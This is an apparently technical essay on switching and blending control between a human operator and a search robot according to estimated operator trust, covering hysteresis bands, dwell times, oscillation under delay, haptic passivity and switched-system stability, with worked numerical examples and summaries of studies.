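Whether an operator intervenes is evidence about trust only if the operator could have chosen otherwise. In autonomous mode, the operator can let the robot drive or take over, and either choice is informative. Once the rule has selected manual mode, the operator is already steering, so a lack of interventions is not evidence of trust.

Software that ignores this difference can underestimate or overestimate trust. Suppose it estimates a 50% probability that trust is high, and the rule then makes the operator do three hard tasks by hand, which reveals nothing about the operator's trust. If the software counts each task as an interruption, Mangalindan and colleagues' figures reduce the estimate to about 0.1%, and the rule will keep selecting manual mode because of its own earlier decision. If the software instead counts each task as one the operator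 didn't interrupt, the same figures raise the estimate to 91%. The robot will then take back the steering, perhaps from an operator who doesn't want to give it up.

Jeevanandam and Jain avoided this problem because their drivers could turn the automation on and off whenever they liked. Using their estimator with a rule that assigns the mode would bring the problem back, since "the operator is driving" would then mostly record the mode the rule had assigned. Even in their experiment, three of the 20 participants never changed modes during the part of the drive used for training, so there was no way to learn what would make them change. The same would be true of an operator locked into manual mode.

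Operators may also decide whether to use automation for reasons other than trust. In the models that Jeevanandam and Jain fitted in 2025, trust affected the use of automation for nine of the 16 drivers, while for three others only perceived risk did. If one of these three operated the search robot and took over near a staircase, the software would record a loss of trust that hadn't happened.

A partial remedy is to log who changed the mode each time and treat only the operator's own choices as evidence of trust. The interface can also let the operator express trust while steering, through buttons like Xu's or a control that offers the steering back to the robot. Without such input, the estimate during manual control is only the model's prediction, which depends on the designer's assumption about the trust target in manual mode.

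That assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose the designer assumes a target of 0.80 when this operator's real target is 0.30, and the robot hands over at 0.50 and resumes at 0.60. After 24 s, the estimate reaches 0.60 and the robot takes the steering back, but actual trust has fallen to 0.43. The operator will probably interrupt soon, giving the software its first real evidence since the handover.

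## Separate switching thresholds and minimum times in a mode

Noise and delay can make the search robot change modes more often than the operator's trust justifies. One standard remedy is a hysteresis band, the gap between the two thresholds in the earlier cycling example. Another is a minimum dwell time, the shortest time the system must stay in a mode after a switch. Neither is specific to robots. In *Robust output stabilization*, Efimov, Panteley and Loría (2009) design both hysteresis and dwell-time supervisors for systems that switch between several controllers.

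### The rules step by step

The software applies its rule whenever a new trust estimate arrives. With a hysteresis band from 0.50 to 0.60, the steps are:

1. If the robot is driving and the estimate is 0.50 or lower, switch to manual mode.
2. If the operator is driving and the estimate is 0.60 or higher, switch to autonomous mode.
3. Otherwise, stay in the current mode.

With a single threshold of 0.55 and a minimum dwell time of 40 s, they are:

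1. If the last switch was less than 40 s ago, stay in the current mode.
2. Otherwise, select autonomous mode if the estimate is 0.55 or higher, and manual mode if it is lower.
3. If this changes the mode, restart the clock.

The combined rule checks the clock first and then the band:

1. If the last switch was less than 40 s ago, stay in the current mode.
2. Otherwise, apply the three steps of the hysteresis band.
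3. If this changes the mode, restart the clock.

The band stops many small fluctuations from changing the mode. Suppose trust is steady at 0.55, and the robot takes a reading every 2 s with an error of 0.05 (one standard deviation), as in the earlier noise example. With a single threshold at 0.55, the mode would change about 15 times a minute, and with the band it would change about five times. But swings wider than the band can still change the mode. In the model by Mangalindan and colleagues, for example, a single interruption can lower the trust estimate far enough to cross almost any band.

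A minimum dwell time of 40 s limits the system to three switches every two minutes, whatever the estimate does. However, it applies whether a change in trust is real or false. With a single threshold and trust steady at 0.55, the mode would still change needlessly about every 42 s.

A third option is to require several readings in a row beyond the threshold before switching. This persistence requirement starts when the estimate crosses the threshold, whereas a dwell time starts when the mode changes. If the 0.50–0.60 band also required three readings in a row, noise would change the mode about once every ten minutes instead of five times a minute, and the response to a real change would be only 4 s later. The improvement depends on the errors being independent, because an error that lasted for several readings would still change the mode.

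### How much the delay costs

In the cycling example, where the trust target is 0.30 in autonomous mode and 0.80 in manual mode, the 0.50–0.60 band produces a cycle of about 49 s. With a band of 0.54–0.56, each turn lasts only

60 × ln(0.26 / 0.24) = 4.8 s

and the full cycle takes about 10 s. In return, the narrower band responds sooner. If trust starts to fall from 0.60, the robot hands over after 13 s instead of 24 s.

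Adding a 40 s minimum time in a mode to the 0.50–0.60 band lengthens the cycle to 80 s. If the robot takes the steering when trust is at 0.60, trust falls to 0.50 after 24 s, but the robot must keep driving for another 16 s, while trust drops to 0.45. In later cycles, trust moves between about 0.47 and 0.63, and the robot hands over the steering about 10 s after trust reaches 0.50.

A band of 0.47–0.63 without a dwell time would produce the same 80 s cycle, and so would a single threshold of 0.55 with the 40 s dwell time. The two designs behave differently when the operator or the situation changes. If the operator's trust had a time constant of 330 s, the wide band would produce a cycle of more than seven minutes, while the single threshold with the dwell time would still switch every 40 s. If a scrape suddenly lowered trust to 0.45, the operator would get the steering at the next reading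 with the band, but the dwell time could delay this by up to 40 s.

Dwell times are hardest on operators who lose trust quickly and regain it slowly. If trust falls with a time constant of 30 s and recovers with one of 120 s, trust reaches 0.50 after 12 s and drops to 0.38 by the end of the robot's 40 s turn. The operator then has to drive for 89 s before trust returns to 0.60, compared with 49 s if the robot had handed over when trust reached 0.50.

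### Slower cycles and deeper lock-in

These rules change how often the mode switches, but not the trust targets that cause the switching. A designer could stop the switching by placing the thresholds beyond the trust targets, at 0.25 and 0.85. A robot that was driving would then keep driving while trust settled at 0.30. The system would look stable in the log, but the operator would be supervising a robot they didn't trust.

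To end the cycle properly, the designer has to raise the trust target in autonomous mode, for example by making the robot slow down before narrow doorways. With the 0.50–0.60 band, the robot would keep the steering if the target were above 0.50. Regular switching is therefore a useful sign that the robot's driving needs attention, and a very wide band can hide that sign.

A wider band also affects lock-in. In the lock-in example, where the targets are reversed, trust settles at 0.30 if the operator keeps driving. This table compares four bands, using the same noise as before:

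| Thresholds | Period in the cycling example | Switches per minute from noise, trust steady at 0.55 | Sudden loss that ends the robot's turn, starting from trust of 0.60 | Sudden gain that ends lock-in, starting from trust of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 and 0.56 | 10 s | 13 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 49 s | 5 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.45 and 0.65 | 102 s | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 0.40 and 0.70 | 166 s | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

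The widest band makes it harder for an early scrape to start lock-in or for a good demonstration to end it. A designer who wants fewer false switches can often do better by reducing the noise first. With the 0.50–0.60 band, averaging the readings in groups of four would reduce the switches caused by noise from five a minute to about one every six minutes, but would add a delay of several seconds.

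Supervised trial periods need particular care when there is a wide band between the thresholds, because the result depends on which mode the software treats as current when the trial ends. Suppose the thresholds are 0.40 and 0.70, and the robot drives well, so trust rises from 0.30 toward 0.80. If the software treats the robot as already in autonomous mode, trust only has to pass 0.40, which takes 13 s. If the software returns to manual mode and applies the upper threshold, trust has to reach 0.70, which takes 97 s.

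### Quick handover and slow return

The two directions of switching can have different waiting times. Suppose the search robot may hand over as soon as the trust estimate falls to 0.50, but can't take back the steering until the operator has driven for at least 40 s. In the cycling example, trust rises to 0.65 during each manual turn, and the robot then drives for 33 s before trust falls back to 0.50. The full cycle takes 73 s, almost as long as with a 40 s minimum in both modes, and the robot never drives with trust below 0.50.

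With this design, the robot loses more driving time to each false alarm. If trust is steady at 0.60, noise pushes a reading below 0.50 about every 88 s. With the band alone, the robot regains the steering about 4 s later and drives 96% of the time. With the 40 s wait, it drives only about two-thirds of the time. Requiring two low readings in a row would reduce these false handovers to about one an hour and delay a real one by only 2 s.

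An immediate handover isn't always safe either. *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* (Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes, 2012) mentions aviation accidents caused by autopilots that disengaged unexpectedly. Unlike an aircraft, a ground robot can usually stop, so the search robot could stop immediately when trust falls too low and wait until the operator is ready to drive.

The danger determines which direction of switching should be quick. In Jiang, Di Franco and Astolfi's *Shared-Control for the Kinematic and the Dynamic Models of a Mobile Robot*, the software takes control from a human driver near an obstacle. The person drives in a safe zone, the software drives in a dangerous zone, and whoever already has control keeps it in a hysteresis zone. The zones depend on the speed the driver requests as well as on distance, so the software steps in earlier when the driver wants to go faster.

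In the researchers' tests, the robot avoided a table, walls and a person walking slowly across the room. But in one simulation with a moving obstacle, the steering command still chattered. A hysteresis band can limit how often control switches without making the steering smooth.

CODA, a planned digital assistant for air traffic controllers, has a manual mode, a mode in which it offers to take over routine tasks, and one in which it takes them over unless the controller objects. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes separate thresholds for increasing and reducing automation. A condition must persist for a set time before the mode changes, and the time for reducing automation is at least as long as the time for increasing it. This suits an assistant that helps when the controller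 is busy, because withdrawing help too early could overload the controller again. Using the same timing for the search robot would keep a distrusted robot driving for longer.

### Advance warning

A warning before the handover gives the operator time to prepare. In the cycling example, the robot could warn the operator when the estimate falls to 0.55 and hand over at 0.50. Trust takes 13 s to fall from the first level to the second, which may be enough time to look up from the map and find the joystick. But a scrape that suddenly lowers trust from 0.60 to 0.45 would leave no time for a warning.

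Noise would trigger false warnings at 0.55 as often as it triggered false switches when 0.55 was the only switching threshold, so the warning should probably have its own persistence requirement.

Controllers who reviewed an early version of CODA at a workshop had 5 s to veto a task transfer, which they considered far too short. They suggested 10 or 15 s and asked for a display covering five or six minutes of past and future changes. Only two expert controllers attended, so these are design suggestions, not measured limits.

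CODA can try to offer such a preview because its software predicts traffic. A trust rule has less information to base one on. Even with a time constant of 330 s, trust in the cycling example would fall from 0.55 to 0.50 in only 74 s, and the robot can't predict every doorway it will scrape.

### How overrides can bring back rapid switching

The operator needs to be able to take the steering at any time, so an override can't wait for a dwell time to expire. This exception can cause rapid switching if the software is allowed to reverse the operator's choice.

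Suppose the trust estimate is 0.65 and the operator takes over to look behind a desk. If the override doesn't restart the clock, the 40 s since the last automatic switch may already have passed. Because the estimate is above 0.60, the software then gives the steering back to the robot 2 s later. The operator takes over again, and the mode keeps changing about as fast as the software can take readings and the operator react. Chiou and colleagues saw a similar conflict when operators left the planned path to look at a hazard sign.

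The simplest fix is to restart the clock after every switch, whoever made it, but make only the software wait. The software can then reverse the operator's decision at most once every 40 s. That still allows about three switches a minute if the operator overrides immediately every time, which would soon become irritating. Staying in manual mode until the operator hands steering back to the software would prevent the conflict, but an operator who was busy or had forgotten about the robot might leave it unused.

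As a compromise, the robot could offer to drive after 40 s and wait for the operator to accept. The operator's answer would also provide evidence about trust during manual driving. An operator who kept declining might have reasons other than distrust, so the robot could offer less often without lowering its trust estimate much.

An operator may also override the software by giving the robot the steering, for example when the estimate is 0.45. Following the band alone, the software would return the steering to the operator at the next reading. But the operator has just chosen to let the robot drive, so the estimate is probably too low. The software should raise the estimate and leave the robot in control at least until the clock expires, unless it detects a danger.

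People who can change modes freely don't necessarily switch rapidly, as Gao and Lee's pasteurisation data showed. Automatic exceptions could cause more trouble, because software can repeat them much faster than a person would.

CODA's rules contain a possible example. The system leaves its most active mode if its estimate of the controller's mental state becomes unavailable or unreliable, and the rules give no waiting time before it leaves. If confidence in the estimate hovered around the minimum, the system could leave the mode repeatedly. It could also return just as quickly unless the waiting time for re-entry restarts after each exit, which the published rules don't specify. Restarting it each time would limit the switching rate while still letting the system leave the mode immediately.

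### What experiments have measured

Most of the experimental evidence comes from aviation and naval systems that switch for reasons other than trust. It shows what frequent or sensitive switching does to people's performance, but it can't provide values for a trust threshold.

Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995), in *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation*, had pilots perform a tracking task that alternated between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 s. The pilots also managed fuel and monitored other systems by hand. Cycle length significantly affected tracking. IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support*, summarise this line of research as showing that more frequent switching improved performance but raised workload ratings. The intervals were fixed, so pilots could learn when to expect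 a change. A search robot's operator would find switches harder to predict, because changes in trust don't occur at fixed intervals.

IJtsma and colleagues at Delft University of Technology tested how readily a system should offer help. Participants directed simulated aircraft and tried to keep them apart. The software counted "self-complicating" decisions, which created more new conflicts between aircraft than the best alternative it could find. It began to suggest solutions after one, two or three such decisions, depending on the condition. Participants had 15 s to accept or reject each suggestion.

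The most sensitive setting, which offered help after one poor decision, was active 24% of the time on average. Participants created significantly fewer conflicts with it than with the least sensitive setting or no support. They also gave fewer heading commands than in those two conditions, and received fewer short-term collision warnings than in any other condition.

Despite the improvement, overall workload ratings showed no clear pattern. Frustration tended to be higher and acceptance lower with the more sensitive settings, but these differences weren't statistically significant. Some participants complained that the suggestions interfered with their plans. They had sometimes deliberately put aircraft on conflicting courses, intending to turn one later, and the software treated this as a mistake.

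The results are based on 16 students and staff members. The researchers excluded two others who performed much worse, and no professional controllers took part. The researchers chose a support period of 30 s after preliminary tests and used it in every condition, so they could not determine from this experiment how long support should last. A shorter period might have caused less frustration, or it might have ended the support before participants could benefit.

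In *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, De Greef and Arciszewski compared a system that adjusted its level of automation with one that didn't. Four Dutch warfare officers and four assistants monitored the area around a simulated ship in demanding scenarios lasting about 20 minutes. Performance was clearly better with the adaptive system, while workload and trust were about the same. With eight participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change in trust. It also didn't compare different thresholds or dwell times, so it supports adaptive automation in general but not any particular switching rule.

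### What designers recommend

Feigh and colleagues advise designers to decide when an adaptation starts, how long it lasts and when it ends. They note that earlier work concentrated on the start. The Delft experiment likewise varied the trigger for support but not the rule for withdrawing it.

Thresholds may also need to change with the situation. *The Impact Of Adaptive Automation Invoking Thresholds On Cognitive Workload* (Rusnock and Geiger, 2013) found in a computer simulation that the relationship between workload and situation awareness depended on both the threshold for starting automation and the task load. A threshold chosen during quiet training runs may therefore work poorly in a busy search.

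CODA's designers haven't published numerical thresholds or waiting times. To help set them, they collected 215 judgements from project partners, students and expert controllers about whether automation should increase, decrease or stay the same in various situations. Veyrié and colleagues treat these judgements as preliminary and recommend that designers record the final settings so that others can check them. CODA can also log which measure crossed which threshold, which would help a team work out why the mode changed.

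A hysteresis band has no effect if no possible score falls inside it, which can happen with CODA's scoring method. The software rates traffic, task load and the controller's mental state as 1, 2 or 3, both now and in the near future. It takes a weighted average of the present and future ratings for each measure, and uses the highest of the three averages as the score. If the two weights are equal, the only possible scores are 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3. Suppose the system moves up a mode at 2.5 and down at 2. No possible score lies between these thresholds, so the band doesn't prevent any switching. Lowering the downward threshold to 1.5 would put 2 inside the band.

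The naval design uses separate triggers for urgent cases and general overload. If the crew hasn't identified an approaching aircraft by the time it reaches a critical distance, the software takes over that case. General overload is harder to detect, so the software combines several signs, including slow reactions, growing differences between the crew's picture of the situation and the software's, and the number of difficult contacts nearby. De Greef and Arciszewski explain that reaction times alone were too sparse and variable to be a reliable trigger.

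The search robot could make the same distinction. It could stop as soon as it touched a door frame, whatever its trust estimate, and let the operator steer it through that doorway. The hysteresis band and dwell time would then apply only to the slower decision about who should drive through the rest of the building.

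## Blending human and robot control instead of switching

Even with a hysteresis band and a minimum dwell time, the search robot's rule gives all the steering to either the robot or the operator. Blended control gives each of them a share at every moment, and the robot's share can rise gradually with trust.

### A weighted sum of two commands

In its simplest form, blending combines two steering commands:

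final command = w × robot's command + (1 − w) × operator's command

The weight w is the robot's share. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) uses this formula for an assistive robot, where 0 means full user control and 1 means full autonomy. If w is 0.7, the robot's command is 10° to the left and the operator's is 20° to the right, the result is 1° to the left. That may be harmless in an open hall, but if the two were steering around opposite sides of a pillar, the robot would drive into it.

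Many systems set the robot's share of control by how confident the robot is about the operator's goal. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025), the share rises with that confidence but never exceeds 0.8, so the person always keeps some control. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) keeps the share at its baseline until confidence passes a threshold, then increases it gradually. *BlenDAgger* (2026) uses an S-shaped curve and gives the person more control when their command differs from the robot's.

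A trust-based version puts the trust estimate in place of confidence. For the search robot, a logistic curve centred at 0.55 would do:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (trust − 0.55)))

The steepness k sets how sharply control shifts between the operator and the robot as trust changes. The weight climbs from 10% to 90% over a range of trust about 4.4/k wide. That range runs from 0.275 to 0.825 when k is 8, but only from 0.53 to 0.57 when k is 100, where the curve is almost a single threshold.

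With a single threshold, a drop in the estimate from 0.56 to 0.54 takes all the steering away from the robot. With k at 16, the same drop reduces the robot's share from 54% to 46%. The feedback loop remains, because the robot's share affects how well the search goes and what the operator sees of the robot's driving. Both affect trust, which then changes the share.

Some blended systems still switch behavior when the operator stops using the input device. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, letting go of the device gives the robot full control. The assistive robot in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* instead stops when the user stops moving the joystick, unless it is already very close to its goal. An operator who kept releasing and grabbing the joystick could cause changes as abrupt as those of a threshold rule.

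### How the robot's share affects trust

To analyse the loop, we need to know how trust responds to a mixture of human and robot control. The simplest assumption is that the trust target lies between the targets for the two pure modes, in proportion to the weight:

trust target = w × A + (1 − w) × M

Some evidence suggests that trust rises with the robot's share of control when the robot is good at the task. In *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust*, Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024) had 24 people guide a robot arm along a path from another room, using a weighted sum of the person's and the robot's commands. Participants reported more trust in the robot when its share was 80% than when it was 20%. The robot's own commands followed the path exactly, so the larger share also cut the average tracking error from 2.2 cm to 0.8 cm.

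That fits the lock-in example, in which a larger share for the robot raises trust. But Pan and colleagues point out that participants may simply have been more comfortable with better performance, and they recommend repeating the work with imperfect robots. Their main analysis compared only two levels of autonomy, so the data can't confirm that trust rises in a straight line between them. The robot's share also stayed fixed during each round, so the experiment measured only the share's effect on trust, with no feedback from trust to the share.

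Giving the robot a larger share of control can also reduce trust. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) warns that systems can frustrate people and erode their trust by often overriding their input without a clear reason. The loop would then have negative feedback, as in the cycling example.

Blending may also make it harder for operators to judge the robot. If the search robot scrapes a door frame while the operator has 40% of the steering, either of them could be at fault. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), a study of blended control, notes that users usually can't see what the robot has inferred about their intentions, which can leave them unsure how it is interpreting their commands. Separate arrows on the screen for the operator's command, the robot's command and the blended result might help.

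### When a steep curve causes lock-in

In the lock-in example, A is 0.80 and M is 0.30, so the trust target is 0.30 + 0.50 × w. When trust is 0.55, the weight w is 0.5 and the target is also 0.55. Trust can therefore stay at that value, at least until something disturbs it.

Suppose a smooth pass through a doorway raises trust by 0.01. The slope of the logistic curve at its centre is k/4, so the robot's share rises by 0.01 × k/4. The target rises by half as much, 0.01 × k/8. If k is below 8, the target has risen by less than trust, and trust falls back toward 0.55. If k is above 8, the target has moved further than trust, which keeps rising after it. A small loss of trust grows in the same way. Trust then leaves 0.55 for one of two stable levels, where the curve has flattened enough to stop it:

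| Steepness k | Stable trust | Robot's share |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.55 | 50% |
| 9 | 0.41 or 0.69 | 22% or 78% |
| 10 | 0.37 or 0.73 | 14% or 86% |
| 20 | 0.30 or 0.80 | under 1% or over 99% |

At a steepness of 20, blending is hardly different from switching, and the two operators who started with trust at 0.50 and 0.60 end up as far apart as before. At a steepness of 10, they drift apart more slowly. After two minutes the gap has grown from 0.10 to about 0.15, compared with 0.45 under the single threshold. A sudden gain of 0.18, instead of 0.25, would be enough to lift the low-trust operator out of low trust, but a sudden loss of 0.18 would be enough to leave the other operator stuck there.

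When k is below 8, there is no lock-in, but recovery can be slow. With k at 6, trust that has been pushed slightly away from 0.55 returns with a time constant of 60 / (1 − 6/8), or 240 s, because the target shifts three-quarters as far as trust does. Someone who watched the operator for only two minutes after a bad scrape could easily mistake this slow recovery for lock-in.

The gentle curve also limits a good robot to half the steering, with trust settling at 0.55, although the robot would earn trust of 0.80 if it drove alone. If the centre of the curve moved from 0.55 to 0.45 and k stayed at 6, trust would settle at about 0.72 and the robot's share at 83%, wherever trust started. The drawback is that a robot with the cycling example's targets, which loses trust whenever it drives, would then get 58% of the steering instead of 50%.

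The threshold is exactly 8 only if the curve is centred halfway between the two targets. Otherwise, two stable levels still require a steepness above 8, but that may not be enough. For example, with the centre at 0.65 and a steepness k of 10, trust always settles at about 0.32, and the robot gets less than 4% of the steering. Early success could not change that, so trust would look locked in on a log even though there is only one stable level.

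### When delay causes oscillation

In the cycling example, A is 0.30 and M is 0.80, so more autonomy means less trust. The target is now 0.80 − 0.50 × w. Trust again has a resting point at 0.55, and without delay it always settles there. Blending removes the cycle that a hysteresis band would produce, but the operator shares the steering with a robot they only half trust.

An old trust estimate can bring the cycle back. Write x for the distance of trust from 0.55 and g for the loop gain, k/8, which is the amount by which the target falls when estimated trust rises by one unit. Close to 0.55, if the estimate is D seconds old,

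60 × rate of change of x = −x now − g × x as it was D seconds ago

At the boundary between an oscillation that dies out and one that grows, x swings with a constant size, so we can try x = sin(ωt), where ω is the speed of the swing in radians per second. Substituting this and matching the sine and cosine terms gives two conditions:

g × cos(ωD) = −1

g × sin(ωD) = 60ω

Squaring both and adding them gives ω = √(g² − 1) / 60. The first condition then gives the delay at which the oscillation begins:

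D = 60 × arccos(−1/g) / √(g² − 1)

For a gain of 2, arccos(−1/2) is 2.09 and √3 is 1.73, so the delay is about 73 s. If the gain is below 1, the first condition has no solution because a cosine never goes below −1, so no delay can sustain an oscillation. At a gain of exactly 1, the required delay becomes infinite, so no finite delay can sustain one either.

| Steepness k | Loop gain | Trust at which the robot's share is 10% and 90% | Delay at which oscillation begins | Period at that point |
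|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.275 and 0.825 | never | – |
| 12 | 1.5 | 0.37 and 0.73 | 123 s | 337 s |
| 16 | 2 | 0.41 and 0.69 | 73 s | 218 s |
| 40 | 5 | 0.50 and 0.60 | 22 s | 77 s |
| 80 | 10 | 0.52 and 0.58 | 10 s | 38 s |

A loop with a single threshold, by contrast, cycles with any delay. With the 15 s delay from averaging 16 readings, the blended loop stays steady up to a steepness of about 55. It also tolerates longer delays when trust changes more slowly. If the time constant of trust were 330 s instead of 60 s, a loop with a gain of 2 would tolerate a delay of more than six minutes.

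At a gain of 2, a delay between about 9 s and the 73 s limit makes trust overshoot 0.55 and swing back and forth, with each swing smaller than the last. Above 73 s, the swings grow until the flat ends of the logistic curve limit them. With a delay of 90 s, trust would eventually swing between roughly 0.46 and 0.64, and the robot's share between 18% and 82%, with each cycle taking about 260 s. The operator would feel the robot's influence rise and fall over several minutes without seeing a change of mode.

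Unlike a threshold, blending never turns a bad reading into a full handover, but every measurement error affects the steering. With k at 16 and the earlier measurement noise of 0.05, the robot's share would jitter by about 20 percentage points (one standard deviation) when trust is near 0.55. Averaging 16 readings would cut this to about 5 points and add a 15 s delay, well within the limit of 73 s. So a designer can usually average much more heavily with a gentle blend than with a threshold.

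All these limits assume the designer knows the trust targets and the time constant. If a robot's failures pulled the target in autonomous mode down to 0.10, the two targets would be further apart and the gain would rise by up to 40% without any change to the curve. A steepness of 4 or 5 allows for that increase, but it also gives a distrusted robot more influence than many operators would like. At a steepness of 4 and trust of 0.30, the robot would still have 27% of the steering.

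### Trust that scales force as well as steering

Some operators steer with a haptic device, such as a motorised lever that pushes back when the robot nears an obstacle. Blending then affects what the operator feels, and the force feedback can become unstable within a fraction of a second, long before trust has time to change.

In *A Mixed-Initiative Haptic Teleoperation Strategy for Mobile Robotic Systems*, Saeidi, Wagner and Wang (2017) used both the operator's trust in the robot and the robot's trust in the operator. They scaled the manual and autonomous commands using a computed estimate of the operator's trust. They used a second number, which they call robot-to-human trust, to scale the force the lever applied to the operator's hand, adjusting the help it gave and the physical effort of steering.

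Broad, Schultz and colleagues (2016), in *Trust Adaptation Leads to Lower Control Effort in Shared Control*, also calculated a robot's trust in its operator, but used it to scale the operator's commands. People steered a simulated crane through mazes. If an operator's path was hard for the controller to follow, the software gave that operator a lower trust score, slowed their joystick commands and filtered out quick movements. This probably creates another feedback loop, because a slower path is easier to follow and so may raise the operator's score on the next trial. When the score was allowed to adapt, the controller needed less effort to follow the operators' paths.

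### How scaling can create energy

Mechanical power is force multiplied by velocity. Suppose the robot's side of the connection exerts 10 N while moving at 0.1 m/s, which is 1 W. If the software halves the force at the lever but doesn't change the velocity, the operator supplies 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 W, and the robot's motors supply the other 0.5 W. Halving the robot's velocity as well would make the power 0.5 W on both sides.

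A constant mismatch is fairly easy to manage because the two sides differ by a fixed ratio, but a scale that changes with trust is harder. For example, an operator might push the lever 0.1 m against a simulated spring whose full force averages 10 N. With the force scaled to 20%, the push takes 0.2 J of work. If the scale rises to 80% before the lever springs back, the lever returns 0.8 J. Its motor supplies the extra 0.6 J, and repeated pushes could make the lever shake or kick.

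In *Passive arbitration in adaptive shared control of robots*, Balachandran, De Stefano and colleagues (2022) point out that when a robot blends forces, scaling them without a matching change in velocities breaks passivity, the property of never giving out more energy than was put in or stored. They also found that an existing method for restoring passivity could let the robot's position drift. Their alternative adjusts the stiffness of a simulated spring instead of scaling the spring's force directly, and it guards against the energy that a change in stiffness can add. They tested it in simulations and on hardware.

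### How the 2017 system stays passive

Wang (2017), in *Trust-Based Control and Motion Planning for Multi-Robot Systems*, identifies the trust-based scalings as possible sources of instability and uses passivity to deal with them. Passive parts, connected properly, form a passive whole, so a designer can treat the lever, the communication link and the robot separately.

Wang (2018), in *Trust-Based Control, Decision-Making, and Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration Systems*, describes different methods for making the lever and the link passive. The lever uses a local feedback controller. The link sends wave variables, which are combinations of force and velocity, instead of sending the two separately. *Stability and Transparency in Mixed Reality Bilateral Human Teleoperation* (2024) explains that even a small delay can destabilise ordinary force feedback, and that wave variables keep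 the link passive under delay but make it somewhat less accurate and less faithful in conveying the feel of the robot's surroundings to the operator. Wang's version also allows for varying delays and scalings.

On the robot's side, a passivity observer keeps a running total of the energy going in and out. When more has come out than went in, a passivity controller adds damping to absorb the excess. In the spring example, the lever would return the 0.2 J that the operator had put in, and the controller would absorb the other 0.6 J. Because the controller acts only when there is an excess, it interferes less with normal steering than constant damping would.

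Passivity proofs don't rule out oscillating trust, because they concern physical energy and trust isn't a force or a velocity. A passive system could let the robot's share of control swing between 18% and 82% every few minutes and still handle every push on the lever safely. Limiting the gain would prevent that swing but wouldn't stop the lever from kicking, so a trust-scaled haptic system needs both protections. Lyapunov and dwell-time proofs address a separate risk, that switching between individually stable modes can make the system unstable.

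### What the experiments measured

Saeidi and colleagues tested their system on 30 people. Task performance was 12.8% higher and workload 10.7% lower than when operators set the level of autonomy themselves. Operators were more satisfied with the system than with manual allocation or an "optimal" method, and trusted it 10.1% more than the optimal one. These results are encouraging for trust-based blending, and the study is a rare one that compared it with a rule that ignored trust. But the 10.1% figure is a difference in trust levels between methods, so it doesn't show whether any operator's trust rose and fell regularly during a run.

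*Reconciling Conflicting Intents* (2024) provides the closest comparison with switching. In its study, 20 people each steered a semi-autonomous mobile robot by several methods. The software used a Kalman filter to estimate trust in both directions, then continuously adjusted the degree of automation by repeatedly planning a short distance ahead with changing weights. This method is related to the weighted sum but doesn't simply average two commands. Compared with binary switching, it reduced workload by 14.3% and improved usability by 9.9%. The robot also balanced quick responses against a smooth path.

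A smooth path doesn't show that the loop is stable, because the robot's share of control could drift up and down over four minutes while each turn stayed smooth. The study's reported outcomes don't include oscillation in trust, so they support gradual transfer as more comfortable for operators but don't show whether the loop settles better than it does with switching.

In *Enhancing Shared Autonomy in Teleoperation under Network Delay*, Gulecyuz, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) addressed the other kind of delay, in the messages between operator and robot. Their robot learns a task from an operator's demonstrations and gradually takes a larger part in it. The weight given to the robot's control depends on confidence in what it has learned relative to the operator's confidence, which they assume is lower when feedback arrives late. An extended form of the passivity observer and controller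 keeps the blended forces stable. With 12 participants, the method improved task performance, the quality of what the robot finally learned, and predictions of the operator's intent. They didn't report measuring trust oscillation either, and they based the weight on confidence, not on an estimate of trust.

A designer can avoid a trust loop by setting the weight according to something that trust can't affect. Chen, Michel and colleagues (2024), in *Network-aware Shared Autonomy in Bilateral Teleoperation*, adjust autonomy according to the connection's delay and jitter. A scrape might still lower the operator's trust, but it wouldn't change the robot's share of control. However, the robot would also keep its share when the operator had good reason to distrust it.

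The lack of data on oscillation is typical of the field. In the survey by Hagenow and colleagues, the most common measure was a workload questionnaire, followed by others such as tracking error, effort, success rate and completion time. Studies with more than two participants had a median of 10. In work on passivity, most recent publications on this type of energy monitoring focus on more realistic force feedback or tolerance of very long delays, according to Panzirsch, Singh and Ott.

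Researchers could look for oscillation with little extra equipment, since the software already calculates the robot's share and could log it. Sessions would have to be long enough to capture several cycles. At a gain of 2, an oscillation that has just begun takes 218 s per cycle, so three cycles last about 11 minutes. Researchers could repeat the run with the robot's share fixed at its earlier average. If the operator's trust still rose and fell at the same pace, the cause would be the building or something else outside the loop.

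## What stability proofs show about switching between modes

The search robot may hold its course well when either its software or its operator is steering, yet swing further and further off course when the two keep taking turns. Control theorists can prove that this won't happen if the system switches slowly enough on average. The standard proof suits the robot's motion better than trust, because it assumes that every mode leads to the same resting point, while a trust loop usually has a different trust target in each mode.

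### How two stable modes can become unstable together

In another invented example, two numbers, x and y, describe the error in the robot's motion. Plotted on a graph, they give a point that is at the centre when the robot is exactly on course. In either mode, the point spirals toward the centre, making a quarter turn every 2 s.

Both spirals are oval, but the one in autonomous mode is 1.41 times as wide as it is high, while the one in manual mode is 1.41 times as high as it is wide. Both shrink by about 10% per quarter turn.

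Suppose the robot is driving and the point is directly above the centre, on the short axis of the wide oval. A quarter turn later, the point is beside the centre, on the long axis. Its distance from the centre has grown by a factor of 1.41 × 0.905, or 1.28, so the error is 28% larger. Another quarter turn in autonomous mode would bring the point back to the short axis, at 82% of its original distance. But if the operator takes over now, the point follows the tall oval. It is already on that oval's short axis, so the next quarter turn increases the error by another 28%.

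If the mode changes every 2 s, the error grows almost twelvefold in 20 s. If the system stays in either mode, the error falls to 37% of its starting value over the same time.

Slower switching doesn't always help:

| Time between switches | Change in error per switch, starting on a short axis |
|---|---|
| 2 s | +28% |
| 4 s | −18% |
| 6 s | +5% |
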